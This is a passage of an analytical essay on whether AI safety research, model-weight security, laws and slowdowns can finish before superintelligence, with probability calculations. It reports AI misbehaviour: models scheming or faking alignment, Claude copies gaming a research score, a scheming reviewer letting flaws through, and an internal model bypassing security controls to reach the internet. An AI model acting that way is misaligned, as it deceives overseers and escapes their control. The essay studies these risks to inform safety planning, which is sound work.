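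Safety research could employ many more people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. Outside the companies, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It has since announced its first 60 grants and raised its total support for alignment research to £27 million. Sixty teams can explore sixty ideas at the same time, which helps a lot if the right idea simply hasn't been tried yet, but much less if the solution needs several discoveries that each depend on the one before.

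A well-funded programme can avoid a little of the waiting by starting every plausible second experiment before the first has finished, then discarding most of the results. But if each step has three plausible successors, covering five steps in advance requires 3⁵ = 243 experiments at the last step alone. Faster chips also shorten each experiment, but they speed up research on making AI more capable too.

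Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that some alignment research needs many years because each idea builds on the last, and that faster AI progress leaves less time for it. Researchers disagree about how much of the field is like this. Testing and filtering can mostly be divided among more people, but developing a theory of why a method should keep working on smarter systems probably can't. Expecting ten times the budget to finish the work in a tenth of the time assumes that *S*, the time needed for steps that must happen in sequence, is zero. A planner who doesn't know *S* should at least avoid that assumption.

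### What has to be ready before AI takes over the research

Most plans for short timelines rely on AI to finish the safety research, so people only have to make the first automated researchers safe enough to continue it. OpenAI set the most explicit deadline for this in July 2023, when it allotted a new team called Superalignment four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team meant to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and use it to align a superintelligence. In May 2024, ten months in, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been struggling to get computing power.

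In *What’s the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He assumed no scientific breakthroughs and no major new laws. Under those conditions he thought two things were the minimum:

- When an AI can replace a top researcher, the company can protect it against most hacking by leading states.
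- The first AI that greatly speeds up research, for example tenfold, isn't successfully *scheming*, which means pretending to share its developers' goals while working towards others.

Hobbhahn's main defence is to keep models reasoning in words that people can read, and to have other programs constantly check those words and the model's actions. To keep the reasoning readable, he would accept doubling the cost of ordinary AI use, and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high. If companies move to models whose reasoning nobody can read, they would need safeguards that hold even if the model is scheming. He called the plan a low-effort first attempt and compared it to adding brakes to a car without considering seatbelts or airbags.

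The roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* goes into more detail. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote it and describe it as a very rough draft, which another writer condensed in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. It is meant for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to 12 months, and has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. Models are still too weak to be a major danger themselves, and too weak to transform safety research.
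2. **Mitigation** begins when models are good enough to help a great deal, and also good enough that scheming becomes a serious concern.
3. **The pause** begins when a model has enough general ability to take over both AI research and safety research. The company stops making it more capable and spends most of its lead on making it trustworthy.
4. **Handoff** is the point where AI systems take over the development of their own successors, and the strategic decisions as well.

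The pause comes late because safety research moves faster once AI can help with it. If AI triples the pace, a six-month pause produces results that would take 18 months without AI. Waiting is also risky, because the company has to run increasingly dangerous models in the meantime.

The preparation phase may already be over. It ends when the multiplier on research labour reaches 3x, and Cotra roughly estimates 10x at Anthropic, although Greenblatt's own estimate earlier in 2026 was only 1.7x. If Cotra is right, the work that people were supposed to do before models became risky is now late.

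Before a handoff, the company first has to rule out scheming, because a scheming model could deliberately do well in tests. Schemers are hard to study directly because they would try not to be caught. Researchers therefore build models that scheme or do something similar, and hope that what works on those also works on schemers that arise unintentionally. The company then needs tests of difficult judgement. One proposal is to train a model only on older writing and see whether it comes up with ideas that people later found to be right. Another is to see whether a model can rediscover unpublished safety research. Finally, the company has to improve the model without just teaching it to pass the tests.

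Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that this cycle of testing and fixing may be too slow to finish. They say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of the whole plan, because a lead of a few months is too short. One *AI 2040* author also conceded, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, that making AI good enough at philosophy to be trusted with a handoff may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

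A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog says that a definitive solution to alignment "could easily take many years" and that the company can't count on waiting that long before it uses early AGI. The essay recommends "bumpers", many separate checks that each give the company a chance to notice a misaligned model and try again. A comment on *The Checklist*, an earlier essay by an Anthropic researcher, asks for much more, namely trustworthy AI at about the level of top experts, followed by over three years before competition forces anyone to build something substantially smarter. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A in *AI 2040* as allowing a cautious decade for solving alignment.

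| Plan | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan | At most 3 months of delay | What a racing company might accept |
| *AI 2040* roadmap for a leading company | Most of a lead of 1–12 months | How far ahead the company might be |
| Comment on *The Checklist* | More than 3 years | What the commenter would want |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 4 years | The company's own target |
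| *AI 2040*, Plan A | About 10 years | What a US–China deal might allow |

The first two figures are guesses about how much time competition will allow, and the people who proposed them think they are too short. "A few months" is therefore an estimate of the time available for alignment work, not of the time it needs. The longer figures, from three to ten years, are judgements rather than measurements.

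One slower alternative to a handoff is copying human minds into computers, so that people could work at AI speed and wouldn't have to trust an AI's judgement. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that a huge effort using powerful AI could do this in three to five years. They consider it almost hopeless for a single company with a short lead.

### Whether AI can do the safety work

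AI already does some safety research well when it has a score to aim at. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as people will have to do with a superhuman system. A result of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in a week. After five more days, the copies of Claude had reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

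When Anthropic later tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some of the copies had also looked for ways to raise their score without solving the problem. Human research also has to go from a first result to a larger scale, and here the AI shortened only the first part of that process.

Searching for hidden flaws in a model is another task where somebody can know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams of people to find it, and three succeeded. Later that year, an AI investigator given the same task found the cause in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another AI combined the findings of many investigators. The AIs used as investigators were much weaker than today's models, and the same test would probably be easy for some current ones.

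Much safety research deals with questions that have no known answer, though, and METR's November tests found models much weaker on such work. Greenblatt and Larsen expect this difference to persist. Training improves whatever can be measured, and it is hard to measure whether an argument about a future system is sound. Models have also become good at writing philosophy that looks valid but isn't.

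Greenblatt has estimated how much speed safety research will gain. While AI raises the productivity of capabilities researchers from 3x to 15x, he expects safety research to go about three times as fast on average. One of his estimates raises the capabilities figure to the power of 0.6:

3^0.6 ≈ 1.9 and 15^0.6 ≈ 5.1

The 15x refers to labour, and AI progress also depends on chips, so overall progress would speed up by less. In the square-root model that Cotra uses, with half of all progress coming from software, labour gains of 3x to 15x make AI progress about 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast. Taking 1.9x as a rough average, a year's worth of AI progress at the old pace would take a little over six months. At 3x, safety researchers would get about 19 months of work done in that time. They would come out ahead, since without AI they would have had 12 months of work for the same amount of progress.

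That advantage is fragile. Suppose AI can't speed up a quarter of safety research, because people are waiting for a training run or watching a safeguard in service, and the 3x applies only to the rest. The overall gain is then:

1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 3) = 2x

Safety researchers would get about 13 months of work done, hardly more than they would without AI. Greenblatt also expects safety to fall slightly further behind once AI passes the 15x level, when a takeoff could be much faster than this calculation assumes.

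The time needed to check results sets a second limit. If a person has to review each piece of work, and the review takes a quarter as long as doing the work themselves would, research can't go more than four times as fast, however quickly the AI works. Review may take almost no time for coding tasks with automatic tests, but checking a new argument about why a method is safe may take a careful reader nearly as long as it took to write.

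Letting AI do the checking removes this limit, but only if the company can trust it. A scheming AI could leave a flaw in its safety research or plant its own goals in the next model, and a scheming AI reviewer could let it through. Hobbhahn hopes that a trustworthy system could compress a century of human safety research into less than a year. That would be a speed-up of more than 100x, compared with Greenblatt's 3x for the earlier period. So AI can shorten much of the later research, but only after people have established that they can trust it, and they have to do most of that work themselves.

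### Protecting models from theft

Safety methods do little good if someone steals the model and removes them. Security also has better estimates of how long it will take to build than any other part of safety work, because much of it consists of familiar things such as buildings, locks, hardware and staff.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each includes everything in the levels below.

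| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-backed hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

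The higher security levels make use of the weights' size, which runs to terabytes. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs at least 200 days to copy it. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits can work without interfering with legitimate use. At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers are using the model.

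According to RAND, Security Level 5 (SL5) was not possible in 2024, and some of the work needed for the higher levels might take years. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would still be "years away" from protecting its AI against rival states even if national security depended on it. Nevo proposed a government programme of two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, so that companies could adopt them quickly if they had to. Installing the tools would take additional time.

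Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, gave a similar figure in *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025 (Thiergart 2025). She said the group wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, by May 2028. She guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 at the time of the talk. She also thought the work needed to happen in one to two years and was starting about three years late.

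Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve an SL3 rating because neither was secure against current AI agents, though it was unsure how to count such agents in RAND's scheme. It said the companies might rate higher on the protection of weights alone. Hobbhahn's minimum is SL4 by the time AI can replace a top researcher, and the Project's forecasters now expect AI more capable than that in 2027. Companies would therefore have to rise at least one level, and probably two, in about a year. Anthropic gave better security as one reason for delaying its next training run in November.

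Much of this work has to happen in sequence. Nevo's plan is to study whether a highly secure data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes that run models without training them, and only then start full-scale construction, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. More money would pay for several prototypes at once, but engineers would still have to test one before they knew what to build. RAND normally advises companies to get one level working before they spend much on the next, but companies that need several levels within a few years are advised to start the slowest parts of the higher levels straight away. Starting with *S* also follows from the formula, since hiring can shorten the rest later.

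Security standards aren't finished either. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force has since brought together more than 50 participants to write one, starting with requirements that companies have to plan for years ahead, such as construction and buying hardware. In July, a workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on both an SL3 standard and the SL5 one. The legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's own framework was still a draft, open for comments until 25 September. Companies can improve their security before a standard is finished, but a law can't easily require them to meet it until then.

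Some of the most valuable secrets are also much smaller than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques for improving AI, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on data leaving a building don't help. RAND lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate set of five security levels. A rival who learns a training method still needs chips and months of work to use it, so protecting the weights would delay the rival somewhat even if the method leaked.

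## Calculating the chance that work finishes in time

Let *D* be the duration of a project and *T* the time until superintelligence arrives, both counted from December 2026. The project finishes in time if *D* is less than *T*.

A planner needs to know the probability that the work finishes before superintelligence arrives, and comparing the median forecasts for each doesn't provide it. By that comparison, a law that should take three and a half years looks too late if the median for superintelligence is three years away, and safe if it is four. But each of those forecasts leaves a large chance that superintelligence arrives much earlier or much later, so the law's chance of being finished in time is similar in both cases.

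### Adding up the arrival dates

For each possible arrival date, multiply the chance of that date by the chance that the work would be done by then. The sum over all dates is the chance of finishing in time:

P(in time) = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × P(*D* ≤ *t*)

The table applies this to an invented project that will probably take about four years. The chances that superintelligence arrives come from the equal mixture of the fast, middle and slow scenarios.

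| Superintelligence arrives | Chance of this | Chance the work is done by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| In 2028 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 2029–2031 | 23% | 50% | 12% |
| 2032–2036 | 16% | 90% | 14% |
| After 2036 | 24% | 100% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | | 51% |

Nearly half of the total comes from the chance that superintelligence arrives after 2036, when almost any project would have finished. Someone who is sure that it will arrive within ten years has to remove that row and rescale the others, which cuts the project's chance of finishing in time to about 35%.

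There is a shortcut if the duration is a fixed number of years, *d*, and the chance of arrival is the same every year, with a median of *m* years:

P(in time) = 2^(−*d*/*m*)

The median works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The chance that superintelligence hasn't arrived is 50% after *m* years, 25% after 2*m* years, and so on.

### A law that takes three and a half years

Consider a project that needs a year to gather evidence, 18 months to pass a law and a year to set up enforcement. Recent studies and AI laws make these durations plausible, though not cautious. If each stage starts when the last one ends, *d* is 3.5 years. With the fast scenario's median of 1.25 years, drawn from the pooled expert forecasts, the chance is:

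2^(−3.5 ÷ 1.25) = 2^(−2.8) ≈ 14%

| Schedule | Fast (*m* = 1.25) | Middle (*m* = 3.5) | Slow (*m* = 13) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages one after another, 3.5 years | 14% | 50% | 83% | 49% |
| Overlapping stages, 2 years | 33% | 67% | 90% | 63% |

The 49% is an average of three very different probabilities, and hardly anyone with a definite view of AI progress would give that figure. People who agree completely about how laws get made can still put this law's chances anywhere from 14% to 83%, depending on how fast they expect AI to progress.

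In the fast scenario, the study has a 57% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives. If it does, the law has a 44% chance of passing in time, and enforcement then has a 57% chance of starting in time. The researchers will therefore probably publish in time, but their work will probably not lead to an enforced law before superintelligence arrives.

Overlapping the stages is the easiest way to improve the odds. Legislators could start drafting six months into the study and pass the law at month 24. If the agency started hiring and writing procedures at month 12, it would be ready when the law passed. Each stage would still take as long as before, but the whole project would take two years.

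Saving 18 months multiplies the chance of success by 2.3 in the fast scenario, by 1.35 in the middle one and by only 1.08 in the slow one. Overlapping the steps also risks wasted work. If the study comes out differently from what the drafters expected, they have to rewrite the bill, and if the bill fails, the agency has hired people for nothing. Someone who believes in the slow scenario could reasonably decide that the extra 7 percentage points aren't worth that risk.

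### When the duration is uncertain

A law may not take exactly 3.5 years. Suppose it is equally likely to take 2, 3.5 or 5 years. In the fast scenario, the chances of finishing in time are 33%, 14% and 6%, which average 18%. Uncertainty about the duration raises the chance from 14% to 18% because finishing 18 months early adds 19 points, while finishing 18 months late subtracts only 8.

A wider spread makes the effect larger. If the work, like superintelligence, has the same chance of being finished in every year, with a median of *d*, then the two are in a race between constant rates and the chance that the work wins is:

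P(in time) = *m* ÷ (*m* + *d*)

With *m* = 1.25 and *d* = 3.5, this gives 1.25 ÷ 4.75, or 26%, compared with 14% for a fixed duration. A project that is too slow on average has a better chance when its duration can vary, because it might finish unusually quickly. In the slow scenario, allowing the duration to vary lowers the chance from 83% to 79%, because the main risk there is an unusually long delay.

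For this project, 26% is too high, because the formula gives an 18% chance that the work will be finished within the first year, even though the study alone takes a year. The formula suits projects that could suddenly succeed, such as a search for a mathematical proof or a campaign waiting for one politician to change sides. For work with several unavoidable steps, the fixed-duration formula gives a closer estimate.

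### What the shortcut leaves out

Real forecasts don't have a constant yearly chance of arrival. Suppose that in the fast scenario superintelligence can't arrive in the next six months, but the median stays at 15 months. After those six months, the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every nine months. The 3.5-year project's chance of finishing in time falls from 14% to 6%, while a six-month project's chance rises from 76% to 100%. Bunching the arrival dates around the median raises the chance for projects much shorter than the median and lowers it for those much longer.

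The deadline may also come before superintelligence does. If the point of no return is *g* years earlier, the project has to finish *g* years sooner, which has the same effect as a delay of that length:

P(in time) = 2^(−(*d* + *g*)/*m*)

A law that limits training arguably has to be in force before the first Superhuman AI Researcher exists, and Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year after that. With *g* = 1, the 3.5-year project's chances of finishing in time are 8%, 41% and 79% in the three scenarios, and their equally weighted average drops from 49% to 43%. Taken literally, the fast scenario then implies a 43% chance that the deadline has already passed. That looks too high, which is another sign that a constant rate puts too much probability on the next few months.

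### The planning fallacy

All these figures depend on a realistic estimate of *d*, and people reliably underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes research by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. The students said they had also finished similar tasks one day before the deadline in the past, but they didn't use that experience in their predictions.

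Planners tend to imagine the steps of their project and have trouble imagining everything that could go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky concluded in 1979 that neglecting the spread of past outcomes is perhaps the largest source of forecasting error, according to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017). The usual correction is *reference class forecasting*, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes in three steps. The planner picks a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

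Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. His own guess had been like everyone else's, but he now realised that about 40% of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

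For the law, an obvious reference class is the frontier AI laws already enacted. The time from first text to binding duties is 1.6 years for Illinois's safety plans, 1.8 for New York's RAISE Act, 1.9 for California's law if the count starts with the vetoed SB 1047, and 4.3 for the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Adding a year for evidence to each and averaging over the four with equal weights gives a 51% chance of finishing in time, so the estimate of 3.5 years holds up well.

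But these laws all passed, and an estimate should also count bills that failed, just as Kahneman's expert had to count the teams that gave up. Suppose the bill has a 25% chance of passing in each yearly session and each failure delays it by a year. The chance of finishing in time is then 6%, 32% and 72% in the three scenarios, or 37% on average. Allowing for failed bills lowers the chance more than making the deadline a year earlier does.

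The weak point of this method is the choice of reference class. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits, even in the construction projects where planners use it most. Four laws are a tiny sample, and they mainly require companies to disclose information. A national limit on training might belong with arms control treaties, which take much longer to complete and whose timing is less certain. It would also be a mistake to decide that AI policy resembles nothing in the past and go back to estimating from the details of the project alone, as the curriculum team did.

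### When the speed of AI changes the duration

So far *D* and *T* have been independent, as if a legislature would take 18 months to pass the same law however fast AI was moving. That is unlikely. The general formula can drop this assumption by using a different duration for each arrival date:

P(in time) = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × P(*D* ≤ *t*, given that *T* = *t*)

Fast progress makes frightening incidents more likely, and these can make governments act faster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and staff who could draft a treaty. But the Fukushima accident in 2011 led only to a non-binding action plan.

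The US Congress advanced several AI bills in the summer of 2026 but enacted none. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, about a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by AI agents and seven weeks after they had published a longer draft. Much of the text already existed, so the attack can't be the main reason the bill came so quickly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

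Rapid AI progress can also overload lawmakers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 became law. When legislators have to deal with deepfakes, biased hiring software and rogue AI systems in the same session, they have less time for each.

Agencies face a similar problem when they ask the public to comment on a proposed rule, because they must respond to every significant point. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in July 2026 that tax officials risk being overwhelmed by comments. AI can write a slightly different version of the same comment for each sender, which makes near-duplicates harder to spot. A 2023 proposal on digital assets drew more than 44,000 comments, according to CFO Brew.

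There is still little evidence that AI is causing the flood. After a wave of emails to Southern California's air-quality regulator, staff contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. But Planning Magazine reports that the regulator didn't conclude that AI had written the messages. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran comments from two federal telecommunications proceedings through a detection tool and found very few written by AI. One of those proceedings had only 61 comments, so it may not have been important enough for anyone to flood.

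Nobody knows whether shocks or overload will have the larger effect, but it is easy to calculate how much each would affect the 3.5-year project.

| Assumption | Fast | Middle | Slow | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same duration in every scenario | 14% | 50% | 83% | 49% |
| Fast AI halves the duration | 38% | 50% | 83% | 57% |
| Fast AI doubles the duration | 2% | 50% | 83% | 45% |
| Fast AI halves it, slow AI doubles it | 38% | 50% | 69% | 52% |

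Overload lowers the average by only 4 points, because the project would probably have failed in the fast scenario anyway. A speed-up of the same proportion raises it by 8 points. The last row accounts for the less obvious risk that politicians will see no need to act if AI improves slowly and nothing alarming happens.

### Why institutions speed up less than research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that faster AI won't speed up everything else enough for laws and treaties to keep up, though some people expect it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They think that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

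They point out that if every part of history sped up tenfold, the same events would happen faster. But people can't think, learn or talk to one another ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed schedules. For people, a century of events in a decade would be like living through the last hundred years while awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day.

If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Haste can therefore reduce the quality of decisions as well as their number, but the finishing formula doesn't measure quality, so it counts a bad law passed on time as a success.

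A smaller example is the American approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine, where the key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this delay may have been partly due to a rule requiring the Food and Drug Administration to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster laboratory work would not have shortened that notice period.

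Their argument is easy to express with the formula. Suppose AI research goes *a* times as fast as it does now and institutions go *b* times as fast. The time to superintelligence shrinks to *m*/*a* and the duration of the work to *d*/*b*, so:

P(in time) = 2^(−(*a*/*b*) × (*d*/*m*))

If research and institutions both double in speed, the chance that a project finishes in time doesn't change. If research doubles in speed but institutions get only 25% faster, a project's chance falls from 50% at today's pace to 2^(−1.6), or 33%. This adjustment doesn't apply to the fast scenario, because its median already includes a speedup in research.

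### Problems that can wait for better AI

A slow project might not need to finish before superintelligence if a later AI could do it instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some work. It says that searching for new drugs by hand is less valuable if AI will soon do it far better, and that preparing now for nanotechnology has limited value because the technology would probably arrive late in a period of rapid progress.

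Waiting makes sense when AI will be able to do the whole job. Suppose a study would take people 24 months, but a year from now AI will be able to do it in two. Waiting for the AI would produce a result after 14 months. Starting now and giving the AI the second half would produce one after 13, so a year of human work would save only a month. But if an agreement needs 20 months of talks and ratification that AI can't shorten, each month of waiting delays it by a month.

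The paper identifies several kinds of work that can't be put off:

- **Problems that come first.** An AI takeover, new weapons or a power grab by the people who control AI could all happen before there is a trustworthy superintelligence to ask for help. If a small group has already seized power, the superintelligence will probably belong to them.
- **Things with long lead times.** Institutions and treaties can take years, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years. Voters can't wait until superintelligence arrives to choose who will be in office at the time.
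- **Rules that set a precedent.** Governments are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones countries build later.
- **Deals that need uncertainty.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share.

The last item is the strongest argument against waiting, because the winner of the race would no longer need the deal, and a smarter adviser wouldn't change that. Such a deal still depends on each side believing that the other will keep its promise, and according to the paper, this kind of commitment is currently difficult between countries.

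Some problems can be postponed. A temporary agreement not to send probes beyond the solar system would give people time to use superintelligence to decide how to govern space, and it may be much easier to finish in time than a permanent set of rules.

### Whether AI can shorten institutional work

Institutions may be able to speed up more than the thought experiments suggest. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes building AI tools for the slow parts of their work. Automated negotiators could search through far more possible deals than diplomats can and handle each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. AI inspectors might check compliance without leaking what they saw, which would remove one of the main obstacles to inspecting data centres.

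The essay argues that even a small head start could matter if it means a tool for reducing a risk exists before the AI that creates the risk. The formula supports this, at least for short timelines. Taking three months off any project multiplies its chance of finishing in time by 1.15 in the fast scenario, but by only 1.01 in the slow one. People can also build these tools without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down dangerous AI usually takes an agreement.

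The US Department of Transportation has already tried to save far more than three months in writing regulations. ProPublica reports that a presenter at a demonstration in December 2025 told staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's chief lawyer later said that a draft should take 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to a version ready for White House review in 30 days. Writing a complex rule normally takes months and sometimes years.

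The document that Gemini produced at the demonstration appeared to lack the actual text of the regulation. Staff worried that mistakes in rules on aircraft or gas pipelines would lead to lawsuits or deaths. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to catch mistakes.

AI has improved a great deal since that demonstration, but someone still has to take responsibility for the result. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff can properly review. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking an AI's claim that it fits every relevant decision could take as long as doing the research from scratch. AI summaries of public comments are hard to check for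 the same reason, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency overlooked an important comment.

Much of the time before a law takes effect also has little to do with writing it. If AI had cut the 99 days that New York's legislature spent on the RAISE Act to ten, the time from first text to binding duties would have fallen only from 667 days to 578. Better tools might also have shortened the governor's negotiations over changes, but not the wait of more than a year for the start date, which was a choice.

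So the benefit depends on how much of a project is work that AI can do. If AI can do half of the 3.5 years of work five times as fast, the project takes 2.1 years and its average chance of finishing in time rises from 49% to 62%. That is nearly as large a gain as from overlapping the stages. If AI can do only a fifth of the work, the project takes 2.9 years and the average rises to about 54%. Based on the New York figures, the lower share seems more realistic for laws. Verifying a treaty involves much more technical work, so AI could help more there.

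Governments also have to be able to use the tools. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) found that private job adverts in the United States were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and attributed the difference to slow procurement, old computer systems and a shortage of technical staff. It predicted that the gap would widen as AI improved. Agencies that put off adopting AI until a crisis may have to install powerful systems with little time to test them and too few experts to supervise them. Buying secure systems and training staff to check the output takes time, so an agency that wants AI to help with an emergency law in 2028 would have to start well before the emergency.

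## Gaining time by slowing AI development

A project that would otherwise finish too late may still succeed if superintelligence arrives later. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, while a pause stops it. Either could come from one company, an agreement among companies, a national rule or an international agreement. The start times below assume that the people in charge have already decided to act.

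| Who slows down | What has to happen first | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its leaders change the training schedule | Days |
| Several companies | They agree on terms, and competition authorities allow it | Months |
| All companies in one country | The government issues an order or passes a law | Weeks with existing agencies, over a year with a new inspectorate |
| Companies in several countries | Governments agree on limits and on how to check them | About a year with human inspectors, longer for a full treaty |

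OpenAI has already slowed its own work. In August 2026 it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach a critical level of hacking ability. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission.

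An agreement among companies would slow more developers. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause some of their research whenever a model fails. Other developers would hear about the result and pause related work, and nobody would resume until they met certain safety thresholds.

Competition law is an obstacle to AI companies agreeing to slow down, since it exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back products. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Officials can give that support quickly. In March 2020, the US competition authorities promised to answer companies' questions about joint COVID-19 projects within seven days.

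In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence, the closest thing to an industry agreement so far. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the message to the companies was to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, so the accord hardly counts as an agreement to slow down.

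The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies pace their work today, with little setup time. If so, the main delay is political. A federal law limiting how capable a model companies may train has perhaps a 5% chance, at best, of approval in 2027.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced the most specific slowdown by any company so far. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues that companies have to slow down enough to develop AI safely. The essay describes three measures:

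- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. This is an experiment.
- The company won't release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

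Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the Project thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is small mainly because smaller-scale research continues during those weeks, and Anthropic's staff can still use existing models to do it.

In a simplified example, a six-week delay sets research back by only a few days. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. Without that model, the researchers need 42 days to do what they could have done with it in 42 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 39.6 days, so they lose about 2.4 days. They can also use whatever they learn during the delay when training starts in January. If the model would have made research 50% faster, they would lose 14 days. A delay therefore gains more time when each new model contributes more to building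 the next.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the Project's estimate, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead over OpenAI while the delay hardly affects when the whole industry reaches a dangerous level.

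One reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and needed the chips for later stages of training anyway. Another points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the first reader's explanation is right, but evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to, and the company has begun giving some of them access similar to an employee's.

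### Waiting periods

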